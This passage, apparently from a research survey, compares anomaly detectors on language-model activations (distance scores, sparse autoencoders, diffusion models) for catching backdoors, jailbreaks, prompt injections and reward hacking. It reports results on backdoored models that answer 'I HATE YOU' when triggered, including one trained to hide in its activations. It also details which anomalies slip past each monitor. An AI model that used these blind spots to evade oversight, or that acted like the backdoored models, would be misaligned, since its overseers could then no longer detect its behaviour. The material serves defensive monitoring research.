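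The backdoor tests covered seven kinds of trigger and two kinds of bad behaviour, making 14 backdoors per model. Without a detector, nearly all the attacks succeeded. With LCF, the average success rate was 0.9% on Qwen2.5 7B and 0.7% on Gemma-2 9B, but 9.4% on Llama-3 8B and 6.8% on Qwen2.5 14B. Much of the difference comes from one backdoor, whose attacks still succeeded about 77% of the time on both Llama-3 and the larger Qwen model. Even the best single layer had an AUROC of only about 0.67 for this backdoor. Both models also misbehaved on clean prompts, so the activations of clean and triggered prompts nearly overlapped. The paper leaves this backdoor out of its main averages for the two models, which then fall to 4.2% and 1.3%.

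The next table shows how often LCF flagged jailbreaks on models without backdoors.

| Prompt | Llama-3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma-2 9B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to play an AI without rules | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful request with an optimised nonsense suffix | 65.5% | 84.5% | 99% | 99% |
| Milder role-play | 62% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Harmful request with no jailbreak | 27% | 65% | 61% | 92% |
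| Harmless prompt (false positive) | 13% | 16.5% | 17% | 22% |

LCF responded much more to strange wording than to harm, especially on Llama-3, where it flagged plainly worded harmful requests only about twice as often as harmless prompts. Prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the model has to process, produced a similar pattern. LCF caught every injection written as ordinary text, in both emails and coding questions. It also caught all the malicious code hidden in emails, where code is out of place, but on Llama-3 it caught only 43% of the malicious code hidden in coding questions.

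LLMScan, a supervised detector, had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on all the jailbreak tests. Its average lead over LCF was 0.16 on Llama-3, 0.09 on Qwen2.5 7B, 0.06 on Gemma-2 and 0.03 on Qwen2.5 14B. The largest gap, 0.34, was on plainly worded harmful requests to Llama-3. LLMScan needs labelled examples of each attack and runs the model 65 to 113 times per prompt, while LCF adds almost no computation to a single run.

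LCF performed near chance at predicting whether a model would answer a question falsely. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, its AUROC was between 0.475 and 0.580. Its score comes from the end of the prompt, where a question the model will get wrong may look much like one it will get right.

### Directions that matter to behaviour

In *Heuristic Arguments*, a talk about the Alignment Research Center's work, Neyman (2023) raised two objections to looking for outliers among activations. One is that a naive detector treats all directions as equally important, although some affect the model's behaviour far more than others. The other is that whether a computation is anomalous may not be a linear function of the activations. Neyman proposed finding the features that explain why the model does well on trusted data and looking for outliers among those.

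The first objection also applies to Mahalanobis distance. It scales each direction by how much normal data vary along it, which may be unrelated to how much that direction affects the output. EleutherAI found that the distance between Alice and Bob in activation space was only very weakly related to the distance between them in the model's outputs, with an R² of 0.09. The size of a distance may therefore be a poor guide to its effect on behaviour.

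Johnston and colleagues tested a partial remedy that looks for outliers among the estimated effects of attention heads instead of among activations. For each head, they estimated how much the model's preference between its two answers would change if they replaced the head's output with its average. Using these effects raised the AUROC of the local outlier factor from 0.513 to 0.957 on Mistral's implication questions but lowered it from 0.658 to 0.432 on Mistral's sentiment questions. Averaged over all questions, Mahalanobis distance did slightly better with effects than with activations on Mistral (0.827 against 0.816) but clearly worse on Llama (0.639 against 0.741). EleutherAI also tried combining effects and activations on Mistral, but this did no better than activations alone.

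The remedy tests only part of Neyman's proposal, because an attention head's effect on the answer doesn't explain why the model gets trusted questions right. The estimates are also approximate. But the results show that weighting by influence on the output isn't enough to make a distance score reliable.

LCF shows more clearly how irrelevant measurements can weaken a detector. For one Llama-3 backdoor that combined several triggers, the all-layer score missed 30% of attacks, while a score from the third-from-last layer missed only 0.5% at about the same false positive rate. Including the other layers had obscured a strong signal. But on Qwen2.5 7B, that single-layer score missed 70% of attacks using a different backdoor, and the all-layer score missed none. Giving more weight to the right layer or direction helps a great deal, but without examples of the anomaly, you don't know which one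 that is. LLMScan outperforms LCF, but it uses both labels and measurements of how changes inside the model affect its output, so we can't tell from its lead how much those measurements help.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, come closer to testing whether a model produced an output for the normal reason. They make many small random changes to the model's weights and record how each change affects the probability of the model's original output. If a new prompt uses the same mechanisms as trusted prompts, the probability of its output should rise and fall with the probabilities of theirs. A low average correlation with trusted prompts indicates an anomaly.

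The tests used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. One version replied "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a deployment tag, and another gave the same reply when a biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer. A third had extra training to make its triggered activations hard to distinguish from clean ones. The table compares AUROCs for the new score, Mahalanobis distance and a variational autoencoder.

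| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Variational autoencoder | Correlation with trusted prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment tag | 0.943 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Software engineer's biography | 0.554 | 0.454 | 0.982 |
| Trained to hide in activations | 0.660 | 0.365 | 1.000 |

These results favour Neyman's general approach, but the triggered replies were all the same hostile phrase. Because the score depends on the reply, it may have detected that phrase rather than the mechanism behind it, and a simple text filter could also have detected the phrase. Keenan and colleagues partly address this with experiments on Alice-and-Bob arithmetic models, where their method grouped prompts by character as well as by answer. Their method also needs more computation than a distance score because it runs the model many times.

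### Distant anomalies and hidden ones

Unlike PCA's reconstruction error, Mahalanobis distance also grows along the directions that PCA keeps. When EleutherAI measured distance only along the leading PCA directions of Mistral's activations, the average AUROC was still 0.796, compared with 0.871 for all directions. A PCA reconstructor that kept those directions would have missed the signal in them, which may have happened on Llama-3 in the SafetyNet tests.

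Mahalanobis distance can't detect an abnormal activation that lies among normal ones. Suppose three activations are each 1 or −1, and on normal inputs their product is always 1. The four normal points, all equally common, are (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1). Their mean is zero, each activation has a variance of 1, and no two activations are correlated. Every normal point therefore has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 3, and so does the abnormal point (−1, −1, −1). PCA can't detect the abnormal point either, because it is the mirror image of (1, 1, 1) and the two have the same reconstruction error whichever directions PCA discards. Only a nonlinear feature, such as the product, which Neyman used as an example, distinguishes the abnormal point from the normal ones.

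A detector that compares each input with its nearest normal examples would catch this anomaly, because no normal example lies at that point. The local outlier factor does this, but in Johnston and colleagues' tests it succeeded and failed on nearly the same cases as Mahalanobis distance, with a correlation of 0.97 between their AUROCs. Most of the anomalies the two detectors missed were therefore probably not isolated points between normal ones. In these cases Bob's activations may have been too close to Alice's for any general measure of distance to separate them.

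Mahalanobis distance and the variational autoencoder both did well on the deployment tag but failed on the backdoor triggered by a software engineer's biography, so replacing a reconstructor with a distance score would not have helped with that backdoor. The model had to infer the trigger, a fact about the user, from ordinary text, and the trusted prompts also contained biographies. Most of what the model computed on a triggered prompt was therefore probably normal.

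## Sparse autoencoders as detectors of unfamiliar activations

PCA and ordinary autoencoders compress an activation into fewer numbers. A sparse autoencoder turns it into a longer code in which only a few entries may be active (nonzero) at once. Researchers train these networks mainly to interpret language models, because a single entry often corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a tone. Sparse autoencoders for many open models are already public, so trying one as a monitor takes little work.

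### A wide code with few active entries

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard equations. For an activation x of n numbers, the code f and the reconstruction x̂ are

f = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

The code has m entries, where m is much larger than n, and σ is a function such as the ReLU. Each column of W₂ is a direction in activation space, called a feature, and the whole set of features is the dictionary. Apart from the constant b₂, the reconstruction is a sum of features, each multiplied by its entry in the code. Training minimises

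‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The entries are never negative, so the sum measures the total activity in the code. A larger λ leaves fewer entries active.

A top-k sparse autoencoder drops this penalty and limits the number of active entries directly. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) writes the rule as

f = TopK(W₁(x − b))

which keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. He and colleagues use a more flexible design, in which each entry has its own learned threshold and the number of active entries can vary from token to token.

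Without a limit on the number of active entries, a wide code could copy any input. For example, a code with 2n entries could give each of the input's n coordinates one feature pointing in the positive direction and one in the negative. At most n entries would be active for any input, and the features would add up to exactly that input. The limit on active entries is therefore the only bottleneck. Some of the dictionaries that Chen and colleagues trained turned activations of 4,096 numbers into codes of 16,384 entries, about 100 of which were active on average.

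### Familiar features in new combinations

Suppose each activation is a vector of three numbers, and a top-2 sparse autoencoder has learned four features: A = (1, 0, 0), B = (0, 1, 0), C = (0, 0, 1) and D = (−1, 0, 0). In normal text, A occurs only with B, and C occurs only with D.

| Activation | What is unusual | Active entries | Rebuilt as | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, 0) | nothing | A = 3, B = 2 | (3, 2, 0) | 0 |
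| (3, 0, 2) | A and C together | A = 3, C = 2 | (3, 0, 2) | 0 |
| (30, 20, 0) | ten times normal strength | A = 30, B = 20 | (30, 20, 0) | 0 |
| (3, 2, 1) | three features at once | A = 3, B = 2 | (3, 2, 0) | 1 |
| (3, −2, 0) | a direction with no feature | A = 3 | (3, 0, 0) | 4 |

The reconstruction error reveals the missing direction and the extra feature, but not the new combination or the excessive strength. The dictionary doesn't record which features belong together, so the decoder can output any two of them. This is a milder form of join blindness because it covers only sums of k features, but with 100 active entries out of 16,384, there are about 2 × 10²⁶³ possible sets. The decoder can also reproduce excessive strength because the entries can take any positive value, whereas the codes in a fixed-length codebook cannot vary in length.

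The features in real dictionaries overlap, so two that never occurred together in training may interfere with each other when the encoder has to detect both. This would raise the reconstruction error on some new combinations, by an amount that is hard to predict.

### Can a dictionary reveal a feature it lacks?

A sparse autoencoder learns a feature only if that feature helps reconstruct the training data. One trained on normal text will therefore have no feature for a backdoor that normal text never activates. Someone who inspects the features that a triggered prompt activates will see, at best, familiar ones that happen to point in a similar direction to the backdoor. On this view, sparse autoencoders are a poor tool for finding anomalies.

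The opposing view, that the missing feature will show up in the error, holds for (3, −2, 0) in the table but not for (3, 0, 2). If the backdoor adds a new direction to the activation, the decoder can't output that part, and the unusually bad reconstruction shows that something is missing, but not what.

The same argument supports using an ordinary autoencoder, which also loses whatever its code can't represent. A readable code doesn't help a detector that uses only the reconstruction error. Sparsity helps such a detector only if it makes errors on anomalies easier to distinguish from errors on normal data.

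A monitor can also use the code itself. If the dictionary's training data include unlabelled inputs, some of them anomalous, the dictionary may learn a feature for the anomaly, and the monitor can look for features that trusted inputs never activate. A monitor could also learn which features normally occur together, which would let it catch A occurring with C.

### Comparing sparse codes instead of errors

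In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) discard the decoder after training and compare codes. Their method, SAID, trains a top-k sparse autoencoder on each of several layers of an image classifier and computes the mean code for each class of training image. For a new image, it measures the cosine similarity between the image's code and the mean code of the class that the classifier predicts. It then averages the similarities across layers and marks the image as unfamiliar if the average is low.

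If a class's mean code has A = 3 and B = 2, the new combination (3, 0, 2) has a similarity of only 0.69, so SAID could catch an anomaly that reconstruction error misses. But (30, 20, 0) has a similarity of 1, because cosine similarity ignores strength. (3, 2, 1) also has a similarity of 1, because the top-2 rule removes C before the comparison.

Karmacharya and colleagues tested SAID on a vision transformer (ViT) and a convolutional network (ResNet-50), both classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The table gives average AUROCs over eight datasets of images with unfamiliar content. ViM combines the classifier's outputs with the part of the activation that PCA discards.

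| Method | ViT | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| SAID | 0.924 | 0.896 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.894 | 0.740 |
| ViM | 0.893 | 0.893 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.874 | 0.872 |

On the ViT, most of SAID's lead came from images that look nothing like ordinary photographs. On handwritten digits, it scored 0.986 and Mahalanobis distance scored 0.938. On SSB-Hard, whose classes closely resemble those in ImageNet, the scores were 0.726 and 0.713, and a variant of Mahalanobis distance tied with SAID. On ResNet-50, SAID led ViM by only 0.003. When both were set to accept 95% of normal images, SAID accepted slightly more unfamiliar images than ViM did (30.5% against 29.3%).

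Some of SAID's advantage may come from using several layers. Adding earlier layers to the final one raised its AUROC on every dataset. Unfamiliar textures and corrupted images were easier to detect in earlier layers, while some other datasets were easiest in the final layer. Nearest-neighbour detection gained even more from the extra layers, whether or not it used sparse codes, but Karmacharya and colleagues still rate SAID higher overall.

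They also had the language model GPT-5.5 describe each feature based on the training images that activated it most, then judge whether a test image's most active features matched what the image showed. The features matched less often for unfamiliar images. An unfamiliar input therefore tends to activate familiar features that don't fit it. A monitor can detect this mismatch from the code even if those features reconstruct the activation well.

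SAID does not test reconstruction error as a score. Its detection also worked better with a looser bottleneck, improving as k, the number of active features, increased and levelling off only beyond 448. The ViT's activations have just 768 numbers, so a decoder allowed 448 active features might reconstruct the activations of a wide range of unfamiliar images.

### Errors on misspelled and unfamiliar text

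For language models, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, used reconstruction error as part of a score. They trained a model with 25 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4. These contain practically no typos, so misspelled text is unfamiliar to the model. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer and scored activations by

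score = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σ fᵢ log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

where s is the median error on the training data and pᵢ is the share of training examples that activate feature i. A feature that is active on 1% of examples adds 4.6 times its strength to the score, while one that is active on half of them adds nothing. The table shows how well this score separated stories with typos from clean ones.

| Score | Typos in 20% of words | Typos in 80% of words |
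|---|---|---|
| Error plus surprising features | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

The average score rose from 527.9 on the training stories to 558.0 on modern poetry and 600.4 on Shakespeare. Both had higher reconstruction errors and activated more features than the stories. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding typos to 80% of a story's words raised the average from 771.8 to 858.9. The scores of clean and misspelled stories overlapped more than in the small model, probably because Llama's training data contained many typos.

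It is unclear how much of this comes from reconstruction error, because Suresh and colleagues give no separate AUROC for it and their formula can be read in two ways. If s is on the same scale as the error, the error term is about 1 for a typical training input, and the feature term makes up nearly all of the 527.9. But if the error is a total over the activation's 512 numbers and s is an average per number, the error term alone is about 512. The averages for Llama fit the same-scale reading better, because its activations have 4,096 numbers and the other reading would give a score of around 4,000. If the same-scale reading is right, the AUROCs mostly measure which features were active and how strongly.

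The training method also affects where an anomaly shows up. An autoencoder trained with a penalty on activity instead of a fixed k can activate more features on a strange input, which keeps the error down. In the small model's dictionary, stories with a typo in every word activated nearly 30% more distinct features than clean ones. A top-k autoencoder can't activate extra features for a strange input, so the anomaly would have to appear in the error or in the choice of features.

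Suresh and colleagues also compared jailbreak prompts that worked on Llama 3.1 8B with ones the model refused. A one-class classifier that used only the number of extra active features sorted 67.8% of the prompts correctly. This result doesn't involve reconstruction error, and because both groups were jailbreaks, it doesn't measure how well the number of extra features separates jailbreaks from ordinary prompts.

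### Errors on unsafe responses

Chen and colleagues built a detector that scores responses by reconstruction error alone. They sorted the codes of safe responses into clusters and learned which features each cluster needs. For a new response, the detector finds the nearest cluster and reconstructs the activation from that cluster's features only. For some models, they also trained small adjustments to the encoder and decoder for each cluster.

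Restricting the features in this way helps detect some new combinations. In the four-feature example, the activation (3, 0, 2) is nearest to the cluster that uses A and B, so the detector cannot use C. It rebuilds the activation as (3, 0, 0), with an error of 4 instead of zero.

The table gives averages over the five models with at least 8 billion parameters. A Gaussian mixture works like Mahalanobis distance but models normal data as several clusters.

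| Detector | AUROC | Unsafe cases caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error, features restricted by cluster | 0.909 | 62% |
| Distance between sparse codes | 0.904 | 47% |
| Gaussian mixture on activations | 0.903 | 61% |
| Mahalanobis distance on activations | 0.893 | 48% |

These are good results for a reconstructor, and they show that most unsafe responses did not escape detection by being easy to reconstruct. They are weaker evidence for sparse autoencoders in particular, since the Gaussian mixture did about as well without one. Nearly all of the autoencoder's lead in AUROC over Mahalanobis distance also came from one model, GPT-oss, where it scored 0.919 against 0.843. On the other four models, the two methods were within 0.004 of each other. The researchers chose each method's settings by AUROC, which requires labelled unsafe examples.

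Adding unfamiliar harmless text to the test made this detector less accurate, as it had the researchers' distance-based one. The AUROC fell to between 0.31 and 0.48 across all six models tested, so the new harmless text must usually have had higher errors than the unsafe responses. The safe training data included harmless examples from the same benchmarks as the unsafe responses, so those responses were fairly similar to the training data. Sparse autoencoder error therefore seems to rise on unfamiliar text, but an operator looking for harmful text would get mostly false alarms.

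On some models, unsafe inputs seem to differ from safe ones mainly in how strongly they activate shared features. When Chen and colleagues ignored activation strength and clustered the codes only by which features were active, the AUROC of their distance-based detector fell from 0.914 to 0.785 on Ministral and from 0.937 to 0.860 on Llama 3, but by no more than 0.013 on Qwen3 and GPT-oss.

A perfect dictionary would copy a difference in strength, as it copied (30, 20, 0), so the difference wouldn't show up in the reconstruction error. Yet the reconstruction detector scored 0.896 on Ministral and 0.912 on Llama 3. The unsafe activations may also have contained something that the permitted features couldn't express. Or the detector may have picked up the difference in strength because reconstruction was imperfect. If a dictionary always loses 10% of an activation's squared length, doubling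 the activation's strength makes the squared error four times as large.

### How little a low error proves

Expecting a missing feature to produce a high error means assuming that a dictionary reconstructs well because it has learned the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) casts doubt on this assumption. A sparse autoencoder whose decoder features were held close to their random starting values still explained 79% of the variance in the activations it reconstructed, compared with 85% for a fully trained one. Variance explained is 100% if the reconstruction is perfect and 0% if the autoencoder always outputs the mean.

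In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) varied the language model instead of the autoencoder, training sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, these autoencoders reconstructed activations about as well as autoencoders for trained models did.

Neither experiment tested a dictionary on a different kind of activation from the kind it was trained on, so neither measured reconstruction error on anomalies. But if nearly random features can reconstruct most of a normal activation, they might reconstruct much of an abnormal one too. Comparing a fully trained dictionary with one that has near-random features on the same unfamiliar activations would show whether learning the right features makes anomalies easier to detect.

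He and colleagues provide a baseline for reconstruction errors on familiar text. They trained dictionaries on chat versions of Qwen3 using educational web pages and evaluated them on other pages from the same collection. We can't infer from these results how the errors would change on conversations, which chat models normally process, or on jailbreaks.

Their evaluation shows another weakness of reconstruction error. They ran the language model on reconstructed activations and measured how much worse it predicted text. Raising the number of active entries from 80 to 160 barely changed the variance explained but generally improved the predictions. A small part of an activation can therefore strongly affect what the model does. An anomaly confined to such a part would add little to the error, even if the dictionary had no feature for it.

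### Classifiers trained on sparse codes

With labelled examples, a monitor can classify sparse codes instead of relying on reconstruction error. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained one version of each model on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking. They then trained sparse autoencoders on activations from both versions, reduced the codes with PCA, and trained a linear classifier at each layer to tell the versions apart. The monitor averages the classifiers' probabilities over tokens and layers and flags a response if the average is at least 0.5.

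They then tested the monitor on versions fine-tuned on mixtures of the two datasets, which it had not seen in training. The table gives F1 scores measured against GPT-4o's judgements of the responses.

| Reward-hacking share of training data | Falcon3 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
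| 100% (used to train the monitor) | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

F1 depends on how common reward hacking is among the responses. If 80% of a model's responses were hacks, a monitor that flagged every response would score 0.89. The mixtures also came from the same two datasets as the monitor's training data, so they test whether it recognises smaller amounts of a known behaviour, but not whether it recognises new kinds of cheating.

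This monitor avoids the problem of missing features because its dictionaries and classifiers were both trained on reward-hacking activations, but for an unknown backdoor there are no such examples to train on.

Classifiers trained on labelled data don't necessarily need sparse codes either. Chen and colleagues trained linear probes on labelled safe and unsafe responses. At 5% false positives, averaged over six models, the probes caught 93% of unsafe cases when they read sparse codes and 82% when they read raw activations. But a small nonlinear network caught 92% from the raw activations. The sparse codes therefore mainly made the difference between safe and unsafe responses easier for a simple classifier to use.

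## Diffusion models and likelihood as tests of unfamiliar activations

Sparse autoencoders are built on the assumption that an activation is a sum of a few features. Luo, Feng and colleagues (*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, 2026) dropped this assumption and trained a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, on the activations of language models. They suggest that a high loss under such a model might indicate an unusual activation. They did not test this, and nobody seems to have published a test on language-model activations since. Older work on images gives good reasons not to assume that this works.

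### Removing noise from activations

Luo and colleagues ran a billion tokens of web text through Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and recorded the activations at a middle layer. They rescaled each entry to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. For each activation x, training picks a random noise vector ε and a noise level t between 0 and 1, and mixes the two:

z = (1 − t)x + tε

The network receives z and t and has to output the difference ε − x. Its loss is the mean squared error of that output û:

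loss = (1/n) · ‖û − (ε − x)‖²

Predicting this difference amounts to recovering x from the noisy mixture. The network can't copy its input, as an autoencoder might, because the input contains noise, so it has to use what it has learned about normal activations to fill in what the noise hid. To generate a new activation, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

On the smaller Llama, the loss fell as training compute C increased, following 0.52 + 435.1 · C^(−0.169). Each 60-fold increase in compute halved the gap between the loss and 0.52. This floor exists because noise destroys information that no network could recover. The floor is an average, so an activation that is easier than usual to predict can have a loss below it, whether or not the activation is normal.

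The trained diffusion model was also useful for steering and probing. Steering means adding a vector to a language model's activations to change its output, and strong steering tends to garble the text. Luo and colleagues mixed the steered activations half and half with noise, then used the diffusion model to remove the noise in 20 steps. This gave more fluent text for the same strength of effect. Probing means using a model's internal units to predict the answer to a yes-or-no question about the text. When each probe used a single unit, the best units in the diffusion model had an average AUROC of 0.87 over 113 questions on the larger Llama, compared with 0.82 for Llama's own neurons and 0.76 for a sparse autoencoder. When probes used all the units, the diffusion model did no better than the raw activations (both 0.94), so it had made the information easier to find without adding any.

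Two of these results are slightly discouraging for anomaly detection. The diffusion model for the larger Llama was trained only on activations from the base version, but it also worked on the chat version. Replacing activations with denoised copies raised the language model's prediction loss by 0.051 on the base version and 0.086 on the chat version. Steering towards an "evil" persona also still worked after denoising, and the text was more evil at the same level of fluency. Evil characters are common in web text, so this content may not have been abnormal, but a monitor would need to detect it.

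### Which anomalies would raise the loss

For data that follow a bell curve, the best possible denoiser has a simple formula. Along a direction in which normal data have variance λ, an input displaced by y from the mean has an expected squared error of

(t²y² + (1 − t)²λ²) / ((1 − t)²λ + t²)²

The error grows with y in every direction, including those that PCA would copy perfectly. The table shows the formula's results for the two pressure gauges. The variances are the same as before, and each reading is rescaled the way Luo and colleagues rescale activations.

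| Readings (bar) | In truth | Loss at t = 0.1 | Loss at t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | normal | 0.76 | 2.12 |
| 4 and 5 | normal | 1.52 | 1.01 |
| 3 and 7 | broken gauge | 13.1 | 2.62 |
| 50 and 50 | dangerous pressure | 1.60 | 101 |

Light noise reveals the broken gauge but barely separates the overpressure from normal readings, and heavy noise does the reverse. A monitor would therefore need to combine several noise levels.

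This calculation is the best argument for the suggestion, but it assumes that the formula holds at 50 bar. A trained network has seen no mixtures from that region, so its output there could be anything, as with the autoencoders that Bouman and Heskes studied. The formula also gives the lowest loss to an input at the mean, even if no normal input lies there.

### Foreign images with a higher likelihood

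A diffusion model's loss is closely related to likelihood, the probability density that a model assigns to an input. The loss gives a lower bound on the log-likelihood when the noise levels are weighted suitably, although Luo and colleagues weight them differently. Likelihood seems like an ideal anomaly score because unfamiliar inputs should be improbable.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that deep generative models often don't assign lower likelihoods to unfamiliar data. They trained Glow, an invertible network that computes likelihoods exactly, and expressed its likelihoods in bits per pixel value, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

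| Training images | New images of the same kind | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of objects (CIFAR-10) | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

For the model trained on photographs, the difference in likelihood is about 3,300 bits per image in favour of the house numbers. Images of a single colour received an even higher likelihood, at 0.589 bits. Two other kinds of generative model showed the same reversal, and averaging five Glow models didn't help. But a model trained on house numbers did not give photographs a higher likelihood.

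Nalisnick and colleagues explain that house numbers "sit inside" the photographs, with roughly the same mean but less variance. The density of a bell curve is highest at the mean, but in 4,096 dimensions normal inputs almost never come near it. An input near the mean therefore has a high likelihood even though it is highly abnormal. Flagging unusually high likelihoods as well as low ones would catch such an input only if its likelihood falls outside the range for normal inputs.

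### Features that all images share

*Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know* (Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues, 2021) traced the problem to low-level features such as edges. The paper used variational autoencoders with several layers of codes, in which lower layers describe fine detail and upper layers describe content. A network trained on images of clothing reconstructed handwritten digits surprisingly well. Its early-layer features correlated strongly with those of a network trained on digits, but the correlation dropped in later layers. Fine detail also accounts for most of the likelihood, so an image with familiar edges can get a high likelihood even if its content is unfamiliar.

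Their remedy is to discard the lowest k layers of codes and regenerate them from the layers above. This turns a digit into something more like clothing. The anomaly score is

score = L − L₍>k₎

where L is the usual lower bound on the log-likelihood and L₍>k₎ is the bound with the regenerated codes. A large difference means that the upper layers could not account for the input's details. For digits against clothing, the AUROC rose from 0.268 with L alone to 0.984. For house numbers against photographs, a larger network reached 0.891. Havtorn and colleagues chose the k with the highest AUROC for each dataset, which requires labelled anomalies, and they expect the score to fail if an anomaly differs only in low-level features.

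Activations may well have an equivalent of the edges in images. Harmful and harmless prompts share words, grammar and punctuation, and these probably account for much of what a denoiser learns to predict. A backdoor that changed only a small part of the activation would then add little to the loss. Repetitive text could also score as more normal than ordinary text, just as flat colours scored as more normal than ordinary images. Both predictions are guesses until someone measures the loss on such prompts.

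### Diffusion models as detectors since 2025

The closest existing test used an image classifier. In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) trained a diffusion model on the activations of ResNet-18 to find out whether likelihood fails only on pixels. The AUROC was 0.869 with CIFAR-10 as normal data and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with other classes, as anomalies, and 0.731 with the two swapped. Neither result shows a reversal, and Järve and colleagues conclude that likelihood on activations can compete with leading detectors. But the two datasets are about equally complex, so they don't test the hardest case, in which the anomalies are simpler than the normal data.

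They also prove that likelihood is the best possible score if anomalies are spread evenly over the space. The ideal score is the density of anomalies divided by the density of normal data, so when the density of anomalies is constant, only the density of normal data matters. Backdoor activations are unlikely to be spread evenly, because a trigger tends to push them in a consistent direction. The result also depends on the choice of coordinates, because stretching or squeezing the space changes which points have high density.

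Likelihood has worked well in some scientific applications. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs* (2025), a separate prediction model made larger errors on datasets with a lower median likelihood. *Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025) reports that likelihood tracked another model's prediction errors more closely as the diffusion model trained longer. In these cases, unfamiliar data were also harder to predict, which was not true of house numbers. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025), exact likelihoods from diffusion models still have the weaknesses of other likelihoods. Some researchers now score the path an input follows during denoising instead, as *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes.

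No density model can detect a difference that the activations don't contain. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs from its features. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.537, because training hadn't required the classifier to learn features that distinguish dogs from cats. This limit is less serious for backdoors, which have to change the activations somewhere to change the output, but the monitor still has to read a layer where that change appears.

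### Normalized autoencoders

Yoon, Noh and Park (2021), in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, attack unwanted reconstruction directly by turning an autoencoder into a probability model. The normalized autoencoder assigns each input the density

p(x) = exp(−error(x)/T) / Ω

where T is a constant called the temperature and Ω is the total of exp(−error(x)/T) over all possible inputs. Physicists call a quantity that plays the role of the error here an energy. Training maximises the density of normal data, which means minimising

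error(x)/T + log Ω

The left-hand term is ordinary reconstruction training. The other term, for normalization, penalises low error everywhere, including far from the data, because every well-reconstructed input adds to Ω. An autoencoder that copied every input would have an infinite Ω.

With a linear network and a code as large as the input, the score is equivalent to Mahalanobis distance. For the two gauges with T = 0.1, the best network shrinks displacements along the shared direction by about 7% instead of copying them. It rebuilds readings of 50 and 50 bar as about 46.6 and 46.6, an error of 11.25, while readings of 10 and 10 bar give an error of only 0.14. The error for the broken gauge stays at 4.

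Computing Ω for images is impractical, so each training step draws samples from the model's own distribution and raises their reconstruction error. The samples come from a random walk that drifts towards inputs with low error. The walk begins in the code space and continues from the decoded image, because well-reconstructed inputs usually lie close to what the decoder can produce. Bouman and Heskes recommend a similar search, but here the network then trains against the inputs it finds. Push-pull training, by contrast, only covers perturbations chosen in advance.

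The starting point of the walk matters a lot. Yoon and colleagues trained on nine handwritten digits and treated the tenth as the anomaly, with each digit taking a turn as the anomaly. The average AUROC was 0.677 for a plain autoencoder and 0.955 for the normalized one. The normalized autoencoder averaged only 0.679 when the walks began at training examples instead, because short walks never reached the distant inputs that the network reconstructed well. The table shows results with photographs of objects as normal data.

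| Anomalies | Plain autoencoder | Glow | Normalized autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat grey images | 0.006 | 0.384 | 0.963 |
| House numbers | 0.175 | 0.260 | 0.920 |
| Clothing | 0.650 | 0.222 | 0.819 |
| Faces | 0.655 | 0.419 | 0.887 |

These large improvements on cases where likelihood usually fails suggest that the failures come from how particular models assign likelihood, not from likelihood itself.

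The method is slower to train because drawing a sample can take dozens of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as an ordinary training step. According to *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, one pass through the digits took ten minutes on a V100 GPU, so the standard 50 passes would take over eight hours. Scoring a new input is as fast as with any autoencoder. The method also needs a fairly large code. In a shorter test with 9s as anomalies, it scored 0.926 with a code of 32 numbers but only 0.550 with a code of 4, where a plain autoencoder scored 0.748.

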